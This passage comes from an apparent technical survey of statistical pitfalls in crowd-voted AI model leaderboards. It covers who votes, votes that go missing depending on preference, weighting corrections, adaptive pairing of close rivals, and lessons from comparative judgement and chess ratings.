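With ten models and ten prompt tags, such as "code" or "creativity", the fit has to estimate 99 differences between models instead of 9. Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculate a 95% interval for each model's rank, and most are wide. DeepSeek-R1 came first on prompts with only the creative-writing tag, but its interval ran from 1st to 7th.

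A few differences were clear. Grok 4 came first on a combination of creative tags and last on a combination of six tags for complex coding tasks, and each interval contained only one rank. But Grok 4 wasn't last on any of the six coding tags alone, and it came first on one of them, domain knowledge. Its last place on the combination comes from adding six separate adjustments, which is correct only if the tags don't interact.

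Rankings are also less precise for types of prompts that are rare. In an older set of about 55,000 battles, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked five models by prompt length. For prompts under 14 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7B clearly last. For prompts over 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have held any rank.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* trains a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for every competing model on that prompt, so it needs no fixed list of tags. An analyst could use such a system to correct the reversal between A and B by predicting both models' results on one common set of prompts and averaging each model's predictions. The prediction for a rare kind of prompt relies on votes from similar prompts, which assumes that prompts the system treats as similar would produce similar rankings. If A had never answered a writing prompt in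 a battle, its predicted score on writing would depend entirely on that assumption.

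## Who votes, who stays silent, and does it change the order?

Even if two models answer the same prompts in the same weeks, their order can depend on who judges the answers. Visitors to a voting site may have different tastes from the people who rely on its ranking. Some visitors also read both answers and leave without voting, which distorts the result if those who prefer one model's answer leave more often than those who prefer the other's.

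These problems need different remedies. A platform that knows its voters' ages can give extra weight to an age group that rarely visits, but it can't do the same for people who left because they preferred a particular answer, since it never learns which answer that was.

### Who are the voters?

Little is publicly known about Arena's voters. In 2024, LMSYS expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the battle log LMSYS released that August identifies each voter only by a code derived from an internet address. The log also records each prompt's language, length and type, so an analyst could weight the votes by language but not by age, occupation or education.

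Arena has sometimes changed whose votes count. Members of its Discord community could once vote on videos other people had requested. When Arena moved video battles to its website, it let only the person who wrote the prompt vote. In March 2026 it dropped its separate category for authors' votes. On 5 May 2026, two weeks after adding OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2, it updated the model's score to reflect "performance across Arena's full user base", which implies that the first score came from a narrower group. Arena's entry on the update doesn't give the size of the change, so it doesn't show how much the choice of voters affected the score.

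Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. The filter should catch people who click at random, but it might also remove votes from people with sincere but unusual tastes.

Standards rose among both returning voters and newcomers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million votes between unchanging models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.9 points a month within the 24,508 voter codes that appeared over at least a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

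The order of the models was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, even though decisive votes were becoming rarer. The people who switched to "both are bad" therefore seem to have come from both models' supporters roughly in proportion to their numbers. But the trend estimate has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month, so the share could have drifted by about 2 points over the period, or roughly 13 Elo points, which would be enough to reorder closely ranked models.

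The French government's voting site, compar:IA, deliberately collects even less about its visitors. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site opened in October 2024 and had over 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of its prompts in French. Visitors need no account, and the site doesn't ask for their age, profession or education. This protects privacy and makes voting easy, but it rules out weighting the votes to match the French population.

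Termignon and colleagues think people already interested in AI are overrepresented among the voters. Schools and universities also use the site widely, and science, technology and education make up 32% of its topic labels. In 2026, the researchers expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through PIX, an online platform for digital skills. If many of those students vote, the change in voters alone could change the ranking.

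### Do different groups prefer different models?

Studies that recruit their own participants can compare groups directly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, received up to four answers and scored each one on a slider. The researchers turned the scores into wins, losses and ties, then ranked the models overall and by region.

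Some models' ranks differed greatly depending on where participants were from. Compared with the overall ranking, llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa, and palm-2 fell four among those from the United States.

Part of this movement is probably noise. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which leaves no more than about 900 for the rest of the world. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants couldn't reliably separate the top ten models.

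The groups also asked different questions. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked more about abortion. Some disagreement remained when people asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, so differences in topic don't explain all of it. But the regional rankings still mix differences in taste with differences in prompts.

The study also found that models chosen by random panels of American men suited the whole American sample less well than models chosen by panels from the full sample. Participants rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others.

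A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age mattered most. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. The study had 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each. Participants chose their own topic, sent at least three messages to both models at once, and then picked a winner or declared a tie.

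| Characteristic | Average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and was first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

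Noise also affects these figures. On average, a model appeared in only 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so a score fitted to one group alone would have a standard error of 25 to 30 Elo points. Petrova and colleagues reduced this noise by fitting all the groups together and pulling each group's scores towards the overall average. The pull is stronger for characteristics that seem to matter little, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast between age and the other two. Still, the groups were similar in size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age moved the ranks about twice as much as the others did.

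Profession matters too, though its average effect seems modest. SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, gets its votes from contributors whose profession, age, education and country Scale AI can verify. These contributors are volunteers who get free access to leading models, according to a Scale product manager in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), so they aren't necessarily representative of the more than 100 countries they come from.

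Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tested whether knowing a voter's profession improved predictions of Showdown votes. Their test statistic was 393, compared with about 209 expected if profession made no difference. The statistic fell to 305 after they controlled for the prompt's topic, so topic accounted for about half of the excess.

For nearly even battles, the excess is about 4 × the number of battles × the squared difference in win probability. If the test covered all 108,176 battles in the dataset, profession typically shifted win probability by about 2 percentage points, or 14 Elo points, and by about 10 Elo points after adjusting for topic. Particular groups can differ by more. Software engineers, for example, rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models notably higher on coding than other people did. The test also seems to treat every battle as independent,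 so if a few engineers cast hundreds of votes each, their personal tastes would look like those of their profession.

A change in who votes probably affects the rankings of models with a distinctive style more than those of models that differ mainly in ability. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found, in a preliminary analysis of Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, that people's tastes differed mainly over features such as length, tone, formatting and readability.

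When groups disagree this much, there may be no single model that serves all of them well. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits Arena votes into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in the pooled votes, but the best possible guarantee for the worst-served group required a mix of four models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaderboards that allow for such differences.

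Voters also differ in how well they can tell good answers from bad ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, studied this with AI judges. They gave each judge k a sensitivity γ_k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

A judge with γ_k near zero chooses almost at random. In simulations, a fit that ignored differences in γ_k between judges gave biased scores, and its confidence intervals missed the true scores more often as comparisons accumulated. But every pair of models had the same mix of judges, so the order should still be right with enough votes, for the same reason that a balanced schedule ranks models by their average win rates. The order could be wrong if the least careful judges mainly saw certain models.

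### Weighting voters to match a population

If a platform knows which group each voter belongs to, it can correct for an unrepresentative mix of voters. Suppose 60% of people under 40 prefer model A to model B, but 40% of older people do. If 80% of voters are under 40, A wins 56% of the votes and leads by 42 Elo points. If only 40% of the people who will use the ranking are under 40, A's share should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, which puts B ahead by 14 points.

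This method is called post-stratification. Petrova and colleagues used it to match their overall ranking to the American and British censuses. Post-stratification removes the bias only if the people who take part resemble the others in their group. Their participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies and employs all three researchers. Older people who join such a panel are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and weighting by age can't correct for that.

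It is also reasonable to weight votes to match current AI users rather than the census. If younger people use AI models more, a ranking for current users should give them more weight than their share of the population.

### When silence depends on preference

Paid participants usually have to give a verdict, but visitors to a public site can simply leave. Whether that matters depends on why they leave. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the basic framework in 1976, and statisticians now distinguish three cases:

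| Type of missing vote | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | A server fault loses one vote in ten, whatever the vote was | Fewer votes, but no bias |
| Missing at random | People with coding questions vote less often, but among people with the same type of question, silence is unrelated to preference | Weighting by question type removes the bias, if the site records it |
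| Missing not at random | People who prefer B vote less often than people who prefer A, even when everything recorded about them is the same | Weighting by recorded details can't remove the bias |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the missing votes can follow a strong pattern as long as recorded information accounts for it.

To see how votes that are missing not at random affect a ranking, suppose 1,000 visitors compare A with B and exactly half prefer each. Of those who prefer A, 60% vote, compared with only 40% of those who prefer B, perhaps because B's answers solve their problem and they go back to work.

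| Visitors | Prefer A | Prefer B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Voted | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Left without voting | 200 | 300 | 40% |

Model A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 Elo points, although the two models are equally popular. With a million visitors instead of a thousand, A would still lead by 70 points, and the standard error would be about half a point.

The size of the error follows a simple rule:

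recorded odds = true odds × (voting rate of A's supporters / voting rate of B's supporters)

Small differences in voting rates can reorder closely ranked models. If 51% of model A's supporters and 49% of model B's voted, A would have a false lead of 7 points, as large as the gap between Arena's top two models.

The model that most people prefer can also lose if its supporters vote less often. Suppose 700 visitors slightly prefer A and 300 strongly prefer B, and that 30% of the first group and 80% of the second vote. B then wins by 240 votes to 210. Some people might accept that result because it gives strong preferences more influence, but most visitors preferred A.

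### What the votes alone can establish

In the 50/50 example, the platform records 300 votes for A, 200 votes for B and 500 visitors who left without voting. Without an assumption about the silent visitors, A's true share could be anywhere from 30%, if they all preferred B, to 80%, if they all preferred A. In Elo terms, A could be anywhere from 147 points behind B to 241 points ahead.

The width of this range equals the share of missing votes. Even if 95% of visitors voted, the range for A's share would be 5 percentage points wide, or about 35 Elo points near an even match.

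Such ranges are deliberately pessimistic. In Cattelan's university example, 91 of the 303 students overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan. Among the rest, Paris won 65% of the time, counting "no preference" as half a win. If all 91 had preferred Milan, Paris would have won only 45%. But a model fitted to all 15 pairs of universities gives Paris a 63% chance of beating Milan, and nothing suggests that the students skipped the question because they liked Milan. Accidental omissions like these are probably close to missing completely at random.

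*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes can change the top of several rankings, including Arena's. This is a worst case because the search targeted the most influential votes, whereas the votes missing from silent visitors are not selected for their effect on the ranking.

Statisticians sometimes model the preference and the decision to respond together. Cattelan mentions an example by Dittrich and colleagues from 2012, a paired-comparison study of what makes a good teacher. Such a model needs an assumption beyond the votes, because very different situations can produce identical records:

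| True share preferring A | A's supporters who vote | B's supporters who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 38% | 100% |

Each row has 300 votes for A, 200 for B and 500 silent visitors. Ignoring the silent visitors is the same as choosing the third row.

Comparing more models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the people who prefer model i vote at a rate v_i, whichever model it faces. Then the recorded odds of i beating j are the true odds multiplied by v_i/v_j. If the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so do the recorded votes, but with scores of s_i + log v_i instead of s_i. A model whose supporters vote 60% of the time gains 32 Elo points on one whose supporters vote 50% of the time. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect this bias, and weighting by pair would not remove it.

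### Comparisons that depend on a person's own ranking

A preference can also affect which items a person compares. In *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) assume that each person has a full ranking in mind but reveals only part of it. They call the process that hides the rest "coarsening". If there are no limits on what coarsening can depend on, the data may be worthless. For example, if people mention an item only when they like it least, even a popular item will seem to be disliked.

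They therefore study a narrower case, "rank-dependent coarsening", in which the positions revealed from each person's ranking don't depend on which items occupy them. In their example, people rank three items with strengths 14, 5 and 1, but reveal only the order of their top two.

| Comparison | True win rate | Win rate in the revealed data | True gap in Elo points | Gap in the revealed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
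| Strongest against middle | 74% | 71% | 179 | 159 |
| Strongest against weakest | 93% | 76% | 458 | 200 |
| Middle against weakest | 83% | 56% | 280 | 41 |

When people compare only their two favourite items, the weakest item appears only when someone likes it unusually well, so it seems much better than it is. The order stays the same, but the gaps between items shrink. An AI leaderboard would have this problem if people chose which models to compare in the same way. Arena avoids it by choosing the models itself and excluding votes from battles in which the visitor picked them.

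Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues write that the distorted win rates no longer fit the original type of model. But the pairwise odds still multiply, since 2.5 × 1.27 is 3.17, exactly the strongest item's odds against the weakest. A Bradley–Terry fit to the three pairs would therefore look perfect even though every gap is wrong.

The scores are unbiased if the process picks every pair of positions equally often. Otherwise they will usually be biased, and Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues aim only to recover the order.

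### Lessons from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest songs or films based on past ratings, have a similar problem because people choose what to rate. Benjamin Marlin, Richard Zemel and colleagues studied it in the 2000s among users of Yahoo's internet radio service. They compared the ratings users had volunteered with ratings from 5,400 people who each rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. The random songs received far more of the lowest ratings than the self-chosen songs did. A system that learns only from volunteered ratings will therefore tend to overestimate how much people would like songs they haven't rated.

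Arena resembles the random part of this study in that it assigns the models, but visitors still decide whether to vote, as radio users decided whether to rate a song.

One remedy is propensity weighting, which is inverse-probability weighting applied to a person's decision to respond rather than to the platform's choice of models. (The propensity is the chance that the person responds.) Suppose people with coding questions vote less often:

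| Prompt | Visitors | Prefer A | Voting rate | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 70% | 20% | 70 | 30 |
| Other | 500 | 50% | 60% | 150 | 150 |

Overall, 60% of visitors prefer A, but A wins only 220 of the 400 votes, or 55%. Giving each coding vote a weight of 5 and every other vote a weight of 1.67 raises A's share to 600 of 1,000 weighted votes, which matches the 60% of visitors who prefer it.

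To do this, the platform must record battles that ended without a vote, since it can't calculate voting rates from votes alone. It must also record what affects whether people vote, which here is whether the prompt was about coding. Without that information, it can only estimate the overall voting rate, 40%, so every vote gets the same weight and A's share stays at 55%.

A doubly robust estimate adds a second safeguard. The analyst predicts the result of every battle, including those without a vote, and uses the actual votes to correct the predictions:

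A's estimated share = average over all battles of [m + (voted / π) × (result − m)]

Here m is the predicted chance that the visitor prefers A, π is the chance that the visitor votes, "voted" is 1 or 0, and "result" is 1 if the vote went to A. (If the visitor didn't vote, the second term is zero.)

The method works if either the voting rates or the predictions are right. If the analyst has the right voting rates but wrongly predicts m = 50% for every battle, the correction averages 20 percentage points on coding prompts and zero on the others. That adds 10 points overall, which raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. If the analyst instead predicts correctly, at 70% for coding prompts and 50% for the others, but wrongly uses a voting rate of 40% everywhere, the prediction errors average zero within each type of prompt, so the estimate is again 60%.

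In the earlier example, A's supporters vote 60% of the time, B's vote 40% of the time, and nothing recorded distinguishes them, so the estimated voting rates and the predicted preferences must both be wrong. The analyst would estimate that everyone votes 50% of the time and predict from the votes that 60% prefer A. The corrections would average zero, leaving the estimate at 60% instead of the true 50%. Post-stratification, propensity weighting and doubly robust estimates all fail here if they use only the recorded details. Adding more voters of the same kind does not help either.

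### Why a small random sample is worth so much

The platform can avoid this bias by choosing some visitors at random and getting a verdict from all of them, for example by paying them. With 25 such verdicts, the standard error of A's share is 10 percentage points, as large as the bias in the volunteered votes, so 25 verdicts are about as accurate as a million volunteered votes. With 400, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, or 17 Elo points.

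Surveying only people who have just left without voting requires even fewer answers. The platform already has the votes of the other half, so an error in A's estimated share among silent visitors shifts A's overall share by only half as much. With 400 answers from silent visitors, the standard error of A's overall share is about 1.2 percentage points, or 9 Elo points.

A random sample can also make the volunteered data usable. In 2016, Tobias Schnabel and colleagues applied propensity weighting to the Yahoo ratings. This method requires the probability that a person will rate a song given how much they like it, which can't be estimated from volunteered ratings alone. The researchers estimated it from the volunteered ratings and a small part of the random ones, then tested their predictions on the remaining random ratings. Weighting almost halved the mean squared error compared with the same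 method without weights.

In the voting example, the same calculation is

voting rate of A's supporters = (A's share of votes × overall voting rate) / A's share in the random sample

or 60% × 50% / 50%, which is 60%. The corresponding rate for B's supporters is 40% × 50% / 50%, or 40%. Weighting the votes by these rates removes A's false lead. The result for this one pair is no more precise than the random sample itself, but the platform could use the same rates for other pairs if people who prefer A and B behave in the same way there. Checking that assumption would take random samples from some of those pairs too.

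Nearly all of the chosen visitors have to answer. If 10% still refuse, A's share is again uncertain by 10 percentage points without an assumption about their preferences. Ranking closely matched models would also require a large sample. To reduce the standard error to half of the 7-point rating gap between Arena's top two models, the platform would need about 10,000 direct comparisons between them from randomly chosen visitors.

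## Does matching close rivals improve the ranking?

Separating two closely matched models can take 10,000 votes, while a few dozen would show that a leading model beats a weak one. A platform with a limited number of visitors may therefore use most of its battles to compare close rivals. This is called adaptive pairing, because earlier results influence which models meet next. It can make scores more precise, but it leaves little direct evidence about how models far apart in the ranking compare, and chance in the early results affects which votes the platform collects later.

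### How much could better pairing save?

The information in a vote is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model beats the other. It is highest, at 0.25, when the two models are evenly matched. If models are spread evenly over 1,000 Elo points and the platform draws pairs at random, the average is about 0.13, so even an ideal pairing rule could at most roughly halve the variance of the scores.

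Lopsided battles are also more useful than these figures suggest, because the alternative is often an indirect comparison. To measure the gap between two models, a platform can compare them directly or split the votes between two matchups, each pairing one of them with a third model halfway between them in strength.

| Gap between the two models | Votes needed through the middle model, compared with direct battles |
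|---|---|
| 200 points | 3.2 times as many |
| 400 points | 1.8 times as many |
| 580 points | the same number |
| 800 points | half as many |

The indirect route is better only when the stronger model would beat the weaker one more than about 96% of the time. It also provides information about the middle model, so a platform that wants to rank every model should pair models somewhat more closely than the table implies, but has little reason to limit battles to immediate neighbours.

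### Sampling where the margin of error would shrink most

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS chose each pair with a probability proportional to

√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance of one observation. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. The rule therefore favours pairs whose margin of error would shrink most.

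If v is the ordinary variance of a vote, p(1 − p), the choice of pair depends more on how many votes the pair already has than on how close the models are. An evenly matched pair with 100 votes is eight times as likely to be chosen as an evenly matched pair with 400, but only 1.7 times as likely as a pair with 100 votes in which one model wins 91% of the time. In the long run, the evenly matched pair would get only about 25% more votes than that lopsided pair.

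LMSYS tested the rule on votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed under random pairing. It needed 16,400 votes to estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed under random pairing.

With 50 models there are 1,225 pairs, so 6,800 votes average fewer than six per pair, and random pairing leaves some pairs with only one or two. Evening out the counts helps a lot when estimating each pair's win rate separately. It helps much less with Bradley–Terry scores, because the fit already combines evidence from many pairs.

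### Placement matches and proximity sampling

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that restricts pairing more strongly. It inserts battles into conversations in two chat apps and had 501,003 usable comparisons among 49 models by July 2025.

A new model first goes through placement matches, which work like a binary search:

1. The platform takes the list of ranked models, or a part of it where the new model probably belongs.
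2. The new model plays a fixed number of battles against the model in the middle of that list.
3. If it wins most of them, the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise it continues in the lower half.
4. The search stops when the win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three models remain. The last opponent's score and the win rate against it give the new model's starting score.

After placement, the platform uses proximity sampling, which pairs models only if their scores differ by less than a threshold. It draws the first model with a preference for those that have rarely met one of their neighbours. It then draws an opponent from the first model's neighbours, favouring those it has met least. (Some battles show three answers, in which case all three models have to be within the threshold of one another.)

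Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings spread over 1,000 points. They recovered the true ratings best when they paired only models within about 150 points of each other. In a related calculation, pairing models with similar ratings (proximity sampling) reduced the total variance of the scores by 37% compared with random pairing when there were 10,000 battles, and by 32% when there were a million. A 37% reduction makes margins of error about 21% narrower, which would otherwise take about 59% more votes.

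### A tournament for AI judges

Xu and colleagues adapted the Swiss system from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar results. Their method, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), adds models to a ranking one at a time. An AI judge compares the new model with a randomly chosen opponent on every prompt in the benchmark. The method then refits the scores, picks the closest-scoring opponent the new model has not yet faced, and repeats the comparison.

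The number of opponents each new model faces is the base-2 logarithm of the number of models already ranked, rounded up. The twentieth model faces 5 opponents instead of 19, and ranking all 20 takes 65 pairings instead of 190. A model joining a leaderboard of 426 would face 9.

In 2,000 random trials for each number of models, SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost exactly as well as rankings from a full round-robin did. The two methods may still have ranked the models differently, since two rankings can agree equally well with Arena's without being the same. SWIM also gets most of its evidence from comparisons between close rivals, where AI judges' preferences are least transitive.

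Chance affects SWIM's results less than a voting site's. Each pairing covers all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, so even the first provisional score has a standard error of about 12 points against its opponent. In one test of Inclusion Arena's method, each placement round had 10 battles. A model with a true win rate of 60% would have a 17% chance of losing most of them, and the search would then continue in the wrong half of the ranking.

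### What narrow matching costs

If models only face close rivals, the table of battle counts, ordered by rating, is full near the diagonal and nearly empty elsewhere. The top and bottom models then have to be compared through a chain of intermediate models. If opponents can be at most 150 points apart and the ratings span 1,000 points, the chain needs at least seven links.

Matching only the closest rivals can leave the gaps between distant models poorly measured. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly over 1,000 points, and 10,000 battles are split equally among the 99 pairs of immediate neighbours. Each gap between neighbours has a standard error of about 35 points, but the gap between the top and bottom models has a standard error of about 344. Widening the band of allowed matches adds routes between distant models, which lowers the effective resistance between them. But too wide a band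 wastes votes on lopsided battles, which is why the best threshold in Wang and colleagues' simulations was neither very narrow nor very wide.

They also replayed 1,093,875 real Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. Proximity sampling did worse than Arena's own sampling when the bands were narrow, and matched it only when the threshold reached about 250 points, which used more than 56% of the votes. At its best, proximity sampling came within 3.07 points of the reference scores with 66% of the votes, while Arena's sampling needed 75% to come within 3.00. That is about one-eighth fewer votes, a much smaller reduction than in the simulations.

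Even this figure needs some caution, because the reference scores came from the full set of votes. Any sampling rule gets closer to those scores as it uses more of the same votes, so the replay measures how quickly each rule approaches the full-data result, which could itself be biased.

A band also makes the ranking depend more on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If the fit exaggerates the gap across each of seven links by 5 points, it exaggerates the total gap by 35, and more votes in the same band would not reduce that error. Reweighting can't restore a balanced mix of opponents either, because pairs outside the band have no votes.

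Some battles in Inclusion Arena fall outside its band. They come from an initial period of random pairing, placement matches, and technical failures, when Qwen2.5-Max replaces an unavailable model. These battles help connect distant models.

Wang and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry suits Inclusion Arena's data better than it suits Chatbot Arena's. They fitted a model with two numbers per competitor, which can represent cycles, and found that Inclusion Arena's results were closer to a single scale. But they kept only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons. If most of those pairs were close rivals, the test was unlikely to detect problems between models far apart in strength.

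### High reliability from coin tosses

The use of comparative judgement in schools offers a warning about pairing on provisional scores. Teachers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices places the pieces on a scale. The adaptive version pairs pieces with similar provisional scores. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

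The usual reliability statistic is

(variance of the fitted scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the fitted scores

In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate this statistic. Jayasinghe and colleagues repeat his warning in their 2026 paper on choosing pairs.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the essays are all equally good and judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin. The true reliability is zero. For scores that are not too far apart, the Bradley–Terry fit gives each essay a score of about

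average score of its opponents + 4 × (share of comparisons won − 1/2)

in log-odds. Under random pairing, the opponents' average is close to zero for every essay. Under adaptive pairing, an essay that wins its early coin tosses meets other early winners. Winning half of its later comparisons then keeps its score high, because its opponents have high scores too.

With 16 comparisons per essay, the results are roughly:

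| Average score of an essay's opponents | Standard deviation of fitted scores | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 87 Elo points | 0 |
| Half of the essay's own score | 174 | 0.75 |
| 70% of the essay's own score | 290 | 0.91 |

More comparisons would shrink the false differences between essays, but the reported reliability would stay the same as long as opponents were matched this closely. The real essays surely differed in quality, so the figure of 0.97 is not entirely an artefact, but the statistic can't be used to tell how much of it is.

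Part of the inflation arises because the usual standard errors treat opponents' scores as known. A leaderboard that calculates its standard errors from the full information matrix avoids that part, but it still has to account for how earlier results determined which models were paired.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive schedules, including Swiss tournaments, can greatly increase the bias in the scores, and that existing penalties do not fix it. The bias may change the order of the essays. Assessors also use reliability to decide how many comparisons they need, so inflated reliability may lead them to stop too early.

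The statistic has some support from tests that split the judges into two groups and compare the resulting scales. Jayasinghe and colleagues report that, in an analysis of 26 assessments, the statistic closely matched the agreement between the two groups. Kinnear, Jones and Davies reached a similar conclusion from 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*.

For adaptive data, a split-half test is convincing only if the pairs are chosen separately for each half. If both halves share one pairing scheme, an essay's early luck affects which opponents it faces in both, so the halves can agree even when the judges are guessing.

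In response to the criticism, Digital Assess made its assessment scheme less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform for these assessments, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

### What happened in chess

Chess players often compete mostly against others from the same country, age group or skill level. Under the Elo system, if both players have the same K-factor, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. So if two groups never play each other, each group's average rating stays the same, even if one group improves.

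Suppose two groups of 1,000 players have the same average rating, and everyone in one group improves by 100 points. In a game between otherwise equal players, the improved one wins 64% of the time. With K at 20, an average game between the groups transfers 2.8 points. Correcting the ratings requires a transfer of 50,000 points, which takes more than 18,000 games between the groups.

If a batch fit like Arena's already had precise scores within each group, only a few hundred new games between the groups would be needed to measure the gap well. Batch fitting therefore avoids much of the drift seen in chess, but it still needs those games.

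In 1987 FIDE, the international chess federation, added 100 points to the ratings of almost all active women, arguing that they mostly played one another and were rated too low compared with men. It excluded Susan Polgar, who had played mainly against men, and she lost first place on the women's list. A single correction for a whole group is crude, because some members have played far more games outside the group than others.

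Ratings can also drift within one connected pool. If a child joins with a rating of 1,000 and improves to 1,600, the extra 600 points come from other players, whose ratings fall even if they play as well as before, which is called rating deflation. Inflation happens when players lose points and then quit, leaving those points with everyone else.

Federations respond partly by giving new and young players a larger K. If a junior with a K of 40 beats an equally rated adult with a K of 20, the junior gains 20 points and the adult loses only 10, so the game adds 10 points to the pool. This was not enough to prevent deflation at the lower levels. In March 2024, FIDE raised every standard rating below 2,000 by 40% of its distance from 2,000, so a player rated 1,500 moved to 1,700. It also raised the minimum rating from 1,000 to 1,400.

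Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from 1995, deals with a related problem by giving each player a rating deviation, or RD, that measures uncertainty. A new player starts with an RD of 350. Playing lowers it, and time away raises it again:

new RD = √(old RD² + c² × time away)

with a maximum of 350. The constant c sets how quickly old results become unreliable. Ratings with a high RD change faster, and a result against an uncertain opponent counts for less. Against an opponent with an RD of 350, for example, Glicko multiplies the effect of the rating difference by 0.67.

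Glicko helps with newcomers and returning players, but it does not solve the problem of isolated groups. Players who often play others in such a group get small RDs, which do not include the shared uncertainty about where the whole group ranks relative to other players.

Online games can separate players into groups by skill, because matchmaking software usually looks for opponents with similar ratings. The rating gap between beginners and experts then depends on long chains of players between them, and it can shift when players join or leave the middle of the chain.

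### When adaptive pairing is safe

Jayasinghe and colleagues proved that adaptive pairing can still lead to the right ranking. They assume that the set of items is fixed, that results follow a Bradley–Terry model, and that every pair keeps receiving at least a minimum share of the comparisons. Under those conditions, their Bayesian estimates converge on the true scores, even though earlier results influence every choice of pair.

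Some rules always choose the pair that looks most informative. In simulations with 15 items and 450 comparisons, a rule that favoured the most uncertain pairs compared only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing 20% of the comparisons at random raised this to 72%. The final rankings were about equally accurate, and the version without random choices was sometimes slightly better.

Connecting 15 items takes only 14 pairs, and the greedy rule used about 51. Because the simulated results followed a Bradley–Terry model, those pairs contained enough information to predict the results of the other pairs. With real votes, the unused pairs might not follow the model, and the platform would have no way to check.

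Giving every pair a minimum chance of being sampled also protects against early luck. Suppose a rule drops a pair if one model wins the first two battles, but otherwise keeps sampling it until the win rate is precise. If the stronger model's true win rate is 60%, its recorded rate is 100% in 36% of cases, 0% in 16%, and about 60% in the rest. The average is about 65%, which exaggerates the stronger model's advantage. If the dropped pair is still sampled occasionally, new votes eventually correct the early result.

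The platform also has to record how likely each pair was to be selected at the time of every battle. Weights based on final vote counts can't remove the bias in this example, but weights based on the recorded chances can, because they give more weight to votes collected after the pair becomes rare.

Reserving some battles for random pairs limits those weights. If a platform chooses 20% of its battles uniformly at random from all active pairs, no vote can have more than five times the weight it would have under fully random pairing, even if all the other battles are between close rivals. If it chooses 5% this way, the limit is 20 times.

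Random battles use up votes. In Wang and colleagues' replay, scores were less accurate when models had to have a minimum number of comparisons than under proximity sampling without that requirement. But the replay measured accuracy against the full Arena fit, so detecting any errors in that fit would not have counted as an improvement.

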